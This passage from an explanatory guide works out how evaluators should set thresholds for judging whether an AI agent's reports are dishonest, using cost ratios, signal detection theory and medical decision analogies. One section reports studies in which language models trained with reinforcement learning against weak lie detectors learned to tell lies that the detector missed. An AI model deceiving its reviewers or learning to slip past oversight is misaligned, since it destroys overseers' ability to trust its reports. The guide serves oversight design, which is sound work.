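If the team hasn't stated a probability, it can look at the reports that only just failed under its old policy. If one in ten of those were dishonest, the policy implied a ratio of 9. The team shouldn't use all its failed reports, because most of them lie well beyond the threshold. At the midpoint, 15% of all failed reports are dishonest, which would suggest a ratio of between 5 and 6. But a report exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of being dishonest, so the true implied ratio is 19.

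A past policy may have been a mistake, or may reflect how many reviewers were available. Official policies also differ. Wynants and colleagues report that in 2013 American cardiologists lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and that a government-backed task force later raised it. The three methods are most useful as checks on one another. If the direct estimate is 20 but the team's managers would accept only five false failures to prevent one false pass, either the estimate includes a harm from false passes that the managers haven't thought of, or the managers know of a harm from false failures that the estimate leaves out.

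### The ratio hidden in the Youden index

Some analysts avoid the question of costs by choosing the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, J. In medicine, J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the team, it is the catch rate minus the false-failure rate:

J = C − F

The statistician W. J. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats both errors as equally undesirable and does not depend on the relative numbers of sick and healthy people. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that equal treatment holds only when half the cases are sick. To see why, let R be the cost ratio and b the base rate. If one false failure costs 1 unit, the average cost of errors per report is:

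average cost = R × b × (1 − C) + (1 − b) × F

Setting R to (1 − b)/b turns this into:

average cost = (1 − b) × (1 − J)

With that ratio, the threshold with the highest J is also the one with the lowest cost. Anyone who chooses a threshold by maximizing J is therefore acting as if the cost ratio were (1 − b)/b:

| Base rate | Cost ratio implied by the Youden index |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
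| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.33 |

The team's J is highest at the midpoint, where it is 0.55. With a base rate of 5%, J implies a ratio of 19, close to the team's own estimate of 20. But suppose a new version of the agent were dishonest only 1% of the time. Moving from the lenient threshold to the midpoint would then add about 50 false failures for each extra catch, more than the 20 that the team considers as bad as one false pass. The lenient threshold would therefore be the better of the two, but J would still be highest at the midpoint.

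Smits points out that it is odd for costs to change with the base rate. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, but an oncologist would hardly consider missing it three or four times worse in one sex than in the other. The index can still be reasonable for screening a population with little disease, if a positive result only sends people to a doctor. Smits objects to using it by default. If nobody knows the costs yet, as when a test is still in development, the test doesn't need a cutoff and the area under the ROC curve is enough.

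The index remains popular. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* recommends it for evaluating any diagnostic test, but acknowledges that doctors, not statisticians, must decide which error is worse. Maximizing the number of correct decisions also implicitly sets a ratio, which is always 1. For the ovarian tumor model, Wynants and colleagues found that the threshold with the fewest errors would miss 12 of every 100 cancers, compared with 2 for the threshold based on a ratio of 16.

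### How people rated an AI that watches railway tracks

If the team asked its evaluators to rate how bad different errors are, their answers might not reflect the consequences very well. Müller (2025) tested how people weigh an AI's errors in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, which reports three experiments with 33 participants each. Participants saw sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had supposedly highlighted everyone it detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand, leaving some people out and, in the later experiments, marking objects such as safety vests. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings.

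The second experiment included both kinds of error:

| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Highlighted everyone and nothing else | 95 |
| Highlighted everyone and also an object | 79 |
| Missed someone | 65 |
| Missed someone over 80 meters away and clear of the tracks | 80 |
| Missed someone on the tracks less than 40 meters away | 38 |

Participants rated the AI lower for misses than for false alarms, but only when the person or object was close to the train. The position of a missed person affected ratings more than any other factor in the study, even though an instruction video had explained that the AI could not judge danger and only had to detect people. Some participants marked the AI down for not highlighting a dangerous object, such as a pram on the tracks, although its task was to ignore objects.

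The ratings were much less sensitive to how often an error occurred. In the first experiment, missing someone in three of the ten images lowered the rating about as much as missing them in all ten. When a sequence contained both a miss and a false alarm, the false alarm lowered the rating by only about 6 more points, compared with 16 when it was the only error. Participants also rated a whole sequence lower than the average of their ratings for its images.

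The ratings would make a poor cost ratio. Relative to perfect performance, an average miss lowered the AI's rating about 1.8 times as much as a false alarm did, and missing a person nearby on the tracks lowered it about 3.5 times as much. But a train that hits a person usually kills them, while braking for a safety vest may only make the train late. These ratios are too low partly because a rating can't fall below zero, however bad the error is. Müller didn't ask participants how many unnecessary stops would be worth one avoided collision, and they may well have given a much higher figure if asked. They were also laypeople, and Müller expects railway or AI experts would have given different ratings.

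The evaluators' instincts can still help the team, because a strong reaction to a particular kind of false report may mean the team left a harm out of its estimate. The participants were right that missing someone on the tracks is worse than missing someone at a distance, even if Müller hadn't asked them to judge that. But if each evaluator applied a personal ratio, a report could pass or fail depending on who read it. *The role of diagnostic skill*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of research on radiologists, notes that doctors' decisions may differ because of skill or because of how they weigh the two errors. Differences in weighting suggest that some patients receive worse decisions than they would if a single planner had set the weights. The team should therefore ask evaluators about costs beforehand and then give them all the same ratio.

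### Anthropic's precautionary safeguards

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had, without having established that the new model needed them. Anthropic's policy requires these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons. Some outside testers also said that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic was still studying the results, but applied the safeguards because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

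A false pass here would have meant releasing a dangerous model with the old safeguards, and a false failure would have meant giving a harmless model the new ones. The plan limited the harm from a false failure in several ways. Anthropic still released the model. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that check inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. The company expected them to block some legitimate requests and raise computing costs moderately, and it offered exemptions to users it had vetted. It could also go back to the old safeguards if further tests showed they were enough. Even an unnecessary activation would have been useful, because Anthropic wanted practice with the new safeguards before it was certain to need them.

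The decision was clearly strict, but we can't infer a cost ratio from it. A company could say it "could not rule out" a danger whether it put the probability at 1% or at 30%. Acting only when the probability is at least 1% would imply a ratio of 99, while acting only when it is at least 30% would imply a ratio of about 2.

In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) credits Anthropic with adopting substantial safeguards while it was unsure they were necessary. His complaint is about a 2023 commitment to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time the company reached ASL-3, including tests that would warn of ASL-4. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no longer contained those detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the 2023 policy in October 2024, and that its board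 must approve changes in consultation with a trust meant to hold the company accountable. Lovely objects that the company still judges its own compliance and faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. Without outside enforcement, a company can relax strict standards when they become expensive to maintain.

### When one error could be catastrophic

Some critics would say that a cost ratio is useless when a false pass could kill millions of people. That harm would so outweigh every other cost that the only sensible threshold would fail every model. Evaluating models would then be pointless, since no evidence could be good enough for a pass.

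The ratio in such cases depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a developer thinks that wrongly passing a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that would do $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million. If failing a trustworthy model costs $10 million, the cost ratio is 10. If the chance of disaster is really 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 1,000, and if it is 1 in 10 million, the ratio is 0.1. Ziosi and colleagues say cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to situations this uncertain, especially when some of the harms are hard to quantify.

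One response is to use a range of ratios instead of a single figure. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the highest and lowest number of false positives they would find reasonable. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* similarly evaluates its model mainly at thresholds from 5% to 30%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to about 2.3. A wide range may still lead to one decision. Of the team's three thresholds, the midpoint has the lowest cost for any ratio from about 10 to 39, so the team can choose it without knowing whether its ratio is 12 or 35. But the developer's range, from 0.1 to 1,000, includes ratios that would justify opposite decisions.

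Ziosi and colleagues also mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. Nobody has tested the method much on the most capable AI models.

Another response is to cap the rate of the dangerous error and make trade-offs only within that limit. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between limits like these, safety engineers commonly require operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing each reduction against its cost. A developer could likewise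 cap the share of dangerous models that its audits pass, and then choose the threshold that meets the cap with the fewest false failures.

Caps work in aviation because engineers can estimate how often parts fail. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead, which Ziosi and colleagues criticize for measuring what a model can do without estimating how likely harm is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but many companies' policies leave none. Choosing the number for a cap also requires a value judgment.

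A team can also set separate thresholds by severity. It usually knows from the job, before anyone reads the report, how much damage a false report could do. It might use a cost ratio of 5 for changes to documentation and 200 for changes to a customer database. The higher ratio then applies only to the few jobs that justify it, and the team can still pass most routine reports.

The objection that a false pass could be catastrophic is weaker when other safeguards follow the evaluation. If later monitoring would stop nine out of ten disasters, the expected harm from a false pass is about a tenth as large. The objection is strongest for an irreversible decision, such as publishing the weights of a model that may be dangerous. If a developer believes a false pass is so much worse than a false failure that no evidence would justify a pass, it should say openly that it won't publish the weights,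 rather than ask evaluators to fail one model after another.

### Who bears the costs

People may agree on how large the losses are and still disagree about the ratio, because the losses fall on different people. The team's estimate of 20 counts only its own hours. If a customer also lost 30 hours to each false pass, the ratio would rise to 80, and the strict threshold would waste fewer hours than the midpoint. A team that leaves out its customers' losses will therefore be too lenient from the customers' point of view, even if its calculations are correct.

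The conflict is sharper for a developer that evaluates its own models. The company bears much of the loss from a false failure, through delays and lost sales, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophic false pass. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the regulator, not the airlines or manufacturers, decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable. AI developers generally set their own thresholds. Some researchers have proposed that panels representing different groups, including the public, help set them.

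False failures harm outsiders too. If a developer holds back a trustworthy model, patients might wait longer for a treatment it would have helped to discover, and a biologist loses time when a classifier blocks a legitimate question. In medicine, Wynants and colleagues argue that patients' views of the harm from each error ultimately matter more than their doctors' views, and the two tend to differ. The team can apply the same principle by listing the people each error harms and asking them for a ratio before it settles on its own.

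## Calculating the threshold

Once the team has a base rate, a cost ratio and a measured d′, it can calculate the threshold that minimizes the expected cost of its errors. The total expected cost is lowest when each report gets the verdict with the lower expected cost, so the calculation starts with a single report.

### The rule for one report

Suppose an evaluator has read a report and puts the probability that it is dishonest at p. Let a false failure cost 1 unit and a false pass R units, where R is the cost ratio. Passing the report does harm only if it is dishonest, so the expected cost is p × R. Failing it does harm only if it is honest, so the expected cost is 1 − p. Failing costs no more than passing when 1 − p ≤ p × R, which rearranges to:

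fail if p ≥ 1 / (1 + R)

At the team's ratio of 20, a report should fail if its probability of being dishonest is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Even a report that is 95% likely to be honest therefore fails. Of 21 reports exactly at the cutoff, one is dishonest on average. Passing them all does 20 units of harm through the one false pass, and failing them all does the same harm through 20 false failures. At any higher probability of dishonesty, passing does more harm than failing.

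*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same rule to donated kidneys, which can stay in the normal allocation sequence or leave it. For its main results, the paper treats wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in. The model therefore keeps a kidney in the sequence only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

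An evaluator who can state p accurately needs only this cutoff. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, prove that it is the best one for any calibrated classifier, meaning that, for example, the classifier's 10% predictions come true 10% of the time. AI safety classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities, and developers usually fail anything above 0.5. If the scores were calibrated, that cutoff would make sense only if a false pass were no worse than a false failure. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two such classifiers, ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard, did best at a cutoff of around 0.1 on a measure that combines catch rate and predictive value.

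Language models can also go wrong when weighing one kind of mistake against the other. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models without special training fail at simple yes-or-no decisions where one mistake is worse than the other. Some of their errors come from weighing the mistakes incorrectly, and others from changing their stated probability when they have to decide. A team using an AI judge should probably ask it only for a probability, without mentioning the decision, and apply the cutoff themselves.

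### From probability to level of suspicion

Human evaluators seldom state probabilities, but the team can work them out from its tests on known-answer reports. Before anyone reads a report, the odds that it is dishonest are b/(1 − b), where b is the base rate. For the team, that is 1 to 19. Reading the report multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evaluator's level of suspicion is among dishonest reports than among honest ones. The evaluator should fail the report if the resulting odds are at least 1 to R, which gives an equivalent rule:

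fail if the likelihood ratio ≥ β, where β = [(1 − b) / b] / R

The evaluator who rated 100 honest and 100 dishonest reports from 1 to 5 gave a rating of 4 to 29 dishonest reports and 9 honest ones. The likelihood ratio for a 4 is therefore 29/9, or 3.2. At a base rate of 5%, the five ratings lead to these verdicts:

| Rating | Likelihood ratio | Probability of dishonesty | Cost ratio 5 | Cost ratio 20 | Cost ratio 100 |
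|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.7% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3.0% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 1.4 | 6.9% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | 3.2 | 14.5% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | 15.5 | 45% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Although the table doesn't depend on the shape of the bell curves, its counts are small enough that changing two ratings could change a result. If the evaluator had given a 4 to seven honest reports instead of nine, a 4 would also fail at a cost ratio of 5.

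The rule goes back to Peterson and colleagues in 1954. *Theory of signal detectability*, a later paper on receiver design, summarizes their result as showing that the best possible detector computes the likelihood ratio. A radar receiver and a person reading reports can therefore use the same rule, even if they assess the evidence in different ways.

β is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold, since the slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio there. Where the curve is steeper than β, a slightly stricter threshold catches enough extra dishonest reports to pay for the extra false failures. Where it is flatter, a more lenient threshold is cheaper. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* works through an example in which missing a disease costs half a year of life and a false positive costs a twentieth of a year. If 10% of the population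 has the disease, the best slope is 0.9, and the test should catch 80% of cases and wrongly flag 17% of healthy people. If only 1% has it, the slope is 9.9, and the figures fall to 42% and 1%.

Developers sometimes weight the two error rates directly, and such weights are easy to misread. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers that look for cyberattack requests in the internal activity of Google's Gemini models. To set the threshold, they gave the false-failure rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and the rate of missed attacks a weight of 5. Weights on rates have to reflect how common each kind of case is, and attacks are very rare, so these weights don't mean that they considered blocking an innocent user ten times worse than helping an attacker. The weights imply a β of 10, so if one request in 1,000 were an attack,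 a missed attack would be counted as about 100 times worse than a false failure.

### The team's threshold

If the two bell curves are equally wide, the team can convert β into a position on the scale of suspicion. At a distance x from the midpoint between the peaks, the heights of the dishonest and honest curves are proportional to exp[−(x − d′/2)²/2] and exp[−(x + d′/2)²/2]. Dividing the first by the second leaves exp(d′x), so the likelihood ratio equals β when:

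c = ln β / d′

Landy points out that the base rate and the costs have separate effects on this position, which add together:

c = [ln((1 − b)/b) − ln R] / d′

The team's two terms are nearly equal, since ln 19 is 2.94 and ln 20 is 3.00. The rarity of dishonesty therefore pushes the threshold toward leniency about as far as the harm of a false pass pushes it toward strictness, so the best threshold is close to the midpoint. According to Landy, airport baggage screeners and radiologists face the same opposing pressures.

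With a d′ of 1.5 and 50 dishonest reports in 1,000, the best thresholds at three cost ratios are:

| Cost ratio | β | c | Catch rate | False-failure rate | Total cost | Cost of passing everything | Cost of failing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 187 | 250 | 950 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 442 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 100 | 0.19 | −1.11 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 766 | 5,000 | 950 |

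Losses are measured in false failures, each of which the team estimated would take half an hour. At a ratio of 20, the team loses about 221 hours to errors per 1,000 reports, compared with 475 if it failed everything. At a ratio of 100, it should fail nearly two-thirds of its honest reports. That is a poor result for a review process, but a more lenient threshold would be worse. At the midpoint, errors would waste as much time as 1,348 false failures, or 674 hours, per 1,000 reports.

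### What the evaluators add

The best threshold can't make up for poor discrimination. These are the lowest total costs the team can reach with better or worse evaluators:

| d′ | Cost ratio 20 | Cost ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluators | 950 | 950 |
| 0.5 | 782 | 950 |
| 1.5 | 442 | 766 |
| 2.5 | 206 | 404 |

At a d′ of 0.5 and a ratio of 100, the best threshold passes only about one honest report in every 1,000, so having evaluators read the reports makes almost no difference. A report passes only if its probability of dishonesty is below 1%, and the average report starts at 5%. To pass it, an evaluator needs evidence that cuts the odds of dishonesty by a factor of more than five, which weak evaluators almost never have. At a ratio of 20, the average report starts almost exactly at the cutoff, so even slight evidence can change the verdict, and the same evaluators reduce the expected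 loss by 18%.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether a test is worth doing. In an example from the National Academies, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat the patient at either probability gains nothing from the test. The team should ask whether any verdict its evaluators could reach would change what it does with the report. If none would, it should spend the money on getting better evidence, for example by making logs easier to access.

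### When the base rate or the cost ratio is missing

The formula is sensitive to the base rate, which the team may know only roughly. At a cost ratio of 20, the best c is 1.07 if 1% of reports are dishonest and −1.07 if 20% are. In both cases, keeping the threshold at the midpoint is worse than making the right blanket decision without reading the reports. If the true base rate is 1%, errors at the midpoint cost 270 per 1,000 reports, compared with 200 for passing everything. If it is 20%, they cost 1,088, compared with 800 for failing everything.

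A team can also set the threshold by capping one error rate, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. The team then doesn't have to specify a base rate or a cost ratio. To catch 95% of dishonest reports, for example, it must set c at −0.89 and accept a false-failure rate of 56%. But a cap still implies a cost ratio, as the Youden index does. At a base rate of 5%, this cap is the best choice only if a false pass is about 73 times as bad as a false failure, and at 1%, only if it is about 380 times as bad. People who choose a round number like 95% seldom check whether they would accept the ratio it implies.

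A cap also needs a margin for error in the known-answer test. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two ways to provide one when setting the threshold of an automatic monitor. The looser method keeps the error rate below the cap on average over many possible test sets. If k of n test cases are errors, it requires:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

With a cap of 5% on false passes and 100 known dishonest reports, the team could choose a threshold that misses up to four of them. With fewer than 19 such reports, no threshold would qualify, even one that caught them all. The stricter method limits the chance that the true rate of false passes exceeds the cap. For 95% confidence, a standard binomial calculation would allow at most one miss among the 100 reports, and no threshold would qualify with fewer than 59. Both methods assume that the test cases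 resemble the real ones.

Schirmer and colleagues mainly capped the rate of false alarms, and the monitors generally stayed within the limit. How much they caught depended on the signal's quality. With false alarms capped at about 30%, monitors that used a separate model to check mathematical reasoning caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while those that used the original model's own confidence caught about half.

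Which rate the team caps also matters. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) focuses on the share of passed cases that are unsafe, which is what someone relying on a passed report would want to know. But if the base rate of dishonest reports rose from 5% to 20%, that share would rise from 1.5% to 6.8% at the midpoint, and the team would break a 2% cap without judging reports any differently. Capping the share of dishonest reports that pass avoids this problem, but is less informative to the reader.

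Minimax is more cautious and chooses the threshold with the lowest worst-case cost. If the team trusts its cost ratio but knows nothing about the base rate, the worst case is either that every report is dishonest, which costs R × (1 − C) per report, or that every report is honest, which costs F. Lowering one of these costs raises the other, so the worst case is least costly when they are equal. At a ratio of 20, they are equal at a c of about −1.10, and the total is about 638 per 1,000 reports at any base rate. The team would choose the same threshold if it believed 21% of reports were dishonest. If the true figure is 5%, the total is still 638, compared with 442 at the best threshold for that rate. If the team could rule out base rates above 10%, it could use a c of −0.53, and the total at 5% would fall to 493. A rough upper limit on the base rate is therefore useful even if the team can't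 estimate the rate precisely.

Worst-case reasoning is most useful for rare disasters, because a short record can't show how often they happen. In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) breaks the expected loss into the frequency of the dangerous event, the chance that the detector misses it, and the size of the loss. Qian recommends reducing the last two instead of relying on an estimate of the first. If the possible loss grows tenfold, the miss rate has to fall to about a tenth to compensate. Qian thinks this takes little effort because detecting danger is usually easier than dealing with it, but for the team, at a d′ of 1.5, cutting the miss rate from 3.2% to 0.32% would raise the false-failure rate from 64% to 89%. Limiting the possible loss, for example by denying the agent access to customer data, might do more good.

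If the cost ratio is the missing input, the team can compare thresholds over a range of ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* does this with seven ratios between 0.1 and 9, fixed in advance. Fixing them in advance matters, because a team that has seen the results might otherwise pick the ratio that favors the threshold it already uses. For this team, a range from 5 to 100 gives these total costs:

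| Threshold | True ratio 5 | True ratio 20 | True ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.89, best for 5 | 187 | 604 | 2,826 |
| c = −0.03, best for 20 | 279 | 442 | 1,308 |
| c = −0.40, a compromise | 376 | 470 | 970 |
| c = −1.11, best for 100 | 615 | 639 | 766 |

The compromise is never more than about 205 above the lowest cost in a column, while each of the others is at least 428 above it in at least one column. The compromise is slightly strict because a lenient threshold leads to much higher costs if the true ratio is high. For AI judges that give probabilities, Flores and colleagues offer a formula and software for averaging this excess cost over a chosen range of ratios.

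### A third verdict

So far, failing a report has meant that someone checks it against the log. The team could instead use three verdicts: pass the report, escalate it for a log check, or fail it outright and redo the job without checking. The hours from its earlier estimate are:

| Verdict | Report is dishonest | Report is honest | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 12 | 0 | 12p |
| Escalate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.5p |
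| Fail | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Escalating a report has a lower expected loss than passing it when 0.5 + 1.5p is less than 12p, which happens when the probability p is above 4.8%. Failing it has a lower expected loss than escalating it when 1.5 is less than 0.5 + 1.5p, which happens when p is above 67%. So the team should pass reports below 4.8%, fail those above 67% and escalate the rest.

In practice, almost no report would fail outright. A rating of 5 corresponds to only a 45% chance of dishonesty, and in the bell-curve model about three reports in 1,000 fall above the upper cutoff.

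The band also depends on how long each log check takes. If a check took an hour instead of half an hour, the cutoffs would be 9.5% and 33%. If it took more than about an hour and 19 minutes, the band would disappear, because the team would save time by redoing every job whose report had more than a 12.5% chance of being dishonest.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980) introduced a similar pair of cutoffs to medicine in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. A doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower cutoff, treats without further tests if it is above the upper one, and tests only if it is in between. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes how this works for children with fever in countries where malaria is common. Without a test, there is a single cutoff for treatment, and fever alone is enough to pass it because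 malaria can kill and the drugs are fairly cheap. A rapid test replaces that cutoff with two, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test.

Unlike the log, most second opinions can be wrong. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to calculate the band for an imperfect test from the original cutoff and the test's likelihood ratios. Suppose the team's second check is another evaluator with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold at the midpoint. A fail multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 3.4, and a pass divides them by the same factor. With a final cutoff of 4.8%, the second opinion can change the verdict only on reports with a probability of dishonesty between about 1.4% and 14.6%. Even this range assumes that the two evaluators make independent errors.

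The band is slightly too narrow if the second evaluator can adjust the threshold to the case. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the usual calculation assumes a test has fixed error rates, although many tests produce a graded result whose best cutoff depends on how likely the disease already was. Ignoring this leads doctors to test too little. The team's second evaluator should therefore know how suspicious the first one was and apply a stricter threshold to more suspicious reports, though this may make the second opinion less independent.

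AI monitoring systems use two cutoffs to save money. In one system that Kramár and colleagues tested, a cheap classifier handles the clear cases, and the roughly 8% that fall between the cutoffs go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as sending every case to the language model. It also made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, though the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

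*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a similar chain to compare the quality of chatbot answers. Cheaper judges pass a case to stronger ones when their confidence is low, and the chain can decline to judge a case. On one set of conversations, it guaranteed over 80% agreement with people while judging almost 80% of cases. But it doesn't guarantee that the human judgments are correct, so it could still approve a lie that fools people.

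### When verdicts train the model

The formula assumes that the threshold does not affect the reports. That assumption fails if a developer uses the verdicts to train the agent, because the agent can learn which lies pass. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They created about 65,000 examples in which someone asks an AI assistant about something awkward it knows, such as a fault in its employer's app. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a lie detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and set the detector's threshold at different levels.

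The answers that training rewarded then depended partly on the detector's results. Simulated reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth, but strongly preferred the truth to a detected lie. Cundy and Gleave assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie.

GRPO is a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers and learns from their scores. With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the detector's catch rate. When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85% of its answers. One model trained against a detector that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, while one trained against a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time.

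The rewards alone don't explain why lying took over at such a high catch rate. If the detector caught every lie with the same probability C, the average reward for lying would be 2 − 3C, which beats the reward of 1 for honesty only when C is below a third. But by trying different answers, the model could find the kinds of lie that the detector missed and tell only those. A catch rate measured before training is an average over lies that training has not yet selected for getting past the detector.

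Results from a different training method support this explanation. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, so the model can't try new lies and see which score well. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic catch rates, and the share rose gradually as the catch rate fell. With GRPO, a strong penalty for departing from the original model also prevented most lying, even at a catch rate of around 70%. When the penalty was weak, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed.

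Cundy and Gleave recommend catching more than 90% of lies, keeping the agent close to a trusted model, reducing exploration during training, and using a separate monitor that is not involved in training. Their detector could catch 91% of lies while wrongly flagging only about 1% of truthful answers, a d′ of about 3.7. At a d′ of 1.5, the team's evaluators would have to fail 41% of honest reports to catch 90% of dishonest ones. If the evaluators' verdicts will be used to train the agent, the team should therefore improve the evaluators' evidence before tightening the threshold.

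Training also changes the cost ratio. The team's estimate of 10 hours for a false pass covers the damage from one report. In training, a false pass also rewards the agent for that kind of lie, so the estimate must include the damage from every later report in which it tells a similar one. A false failure may matter less than usual. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a version that rejected every flagged answer without sending it to an expensive reviewer. It produced about as little undetected deception as the full procedure, even when the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of truthful answers. This may be partly because every comparison was between a truth and a lie. If the detector flagged both, they received the same score, so the model didn't learn to prefer either. Ordinary training data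 also includes comparisons between two honest answers, where a false failure would punish one of them.

At a catch rate of 99%, the larger models in the follow-up study told fewer undetected lies, which made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. But the detectors worked well only on answers like those they were trained on. A detector that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers at high catch rates. *Did you lie?* (2026) found a similar weakness in detectors that use a model's internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions. They did much worse on models that researchers had trained to deceive than on models that were simply instructed to lie.

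Both training studies used simulated reviewers and lies that the conversation itself contradicted, so the danger point of 70 to 75% may not apply elsewhere. The danger point probably depends on how varied the possible lies are and how freely the model can explore them. Many answers from the trained model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's cutoff but well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but also caused more false failures. After each round of training, the team should recalculate the threshold from the new d′ and base rate.

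## Getting evaluators to apply the threshold

The team has calculated that it should fail any report with at least a 4.8% chance of being dishonest, which corresponds to a c of −0.03. Evaluators can't see either number when they read a report. The team can explain how strict to be and let them pass or fail each report, or it can ask them only to rate how suspicious each report is and apply the cutoff to their ratings afterwards.

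### Verdicts or ratings

Evaluators who give verdicts have to turn the team's threshold into a sense of how suspicious they should be before they fail a report. Telling them to fail anything with a 5% chance of being dishonest probably won't be enough, because few people know what a suspicion of 5% feels like. They also need to practise on reports already known to be honest or dishonest, with feedback, until they catch about 78% of the dishonest ones and fail about 24% of the honest ones. If the base rate or the cost ratio changes, they have to practise again.

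Ratings require more work from the team and less from the evaluators. The scale needs enough levels to give the team a choice of cutoffs. The team also needs enough known-answer reports to work out the likelihood ratio for each rating, and evaluators have to use the scale consistently over time. The team can then move the threshold without retraining anyone. If false passes turned out to be more harmful than expected, the team could lower the cutoff from a 3 to a 2 the same day and apply the new cutoff to old reports. It couldn't apply a new threshold to saved pass/fail verdicts, because a pass doesn't record how close the report came to failing.

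Ratings are also better if the team wants separate thresholds for changes to documentation and changes to a customer database. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews experiments in which people had to look for faint and obvious targets at the same time. The two kinds of target needed different thresholds, but people seemed to use one compromise threshold that suited neither. Evaluators who switch between documentation and database changes might do the same.

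Verdicts make more sense when someone must act immediately, for example to stop an agent in the middle of a job.

### How far people move their threshold

Experiments on perception give another reason to prefer ratings. People who give verdicts usually move their threshold in the right direction when the base rate or the payoffs change, but not far enough. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, showed 319 people two squares for 0.3 seconds and asked which contained more dots. In some trials, they told people that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. Either change makes β equal to 3, so both call for the same shift at a given d′. These are the median results when the left side was favored:

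| What people learned | When they learned it | Actual c | Best c | Share of the shift made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left is three times as likely | Before the squares | 0.58 | 0.76 | 76% |
| Left is three times as likely | After the squares | 0.75 | 0.95 | 79% |
| Left pays three times as much | Before the squares | 0.19 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Left pays three times as much | After the squares | 0.30 | 0.73 | 41% |

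The results were similar when the right side was favored. However, the researchers told people that the favored side was correct in 75% of trials, when the actual rate was 66%, so a shift that looked too small may have been large enough. The payoffs were as stated, so this doesn't explain the much larger shortfall when payoffs favored one side. People's d′ also fell by about 0.1 to 0.3 when they had to use a shifted threshold, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to people placing it inconsistently from one trial to the next.

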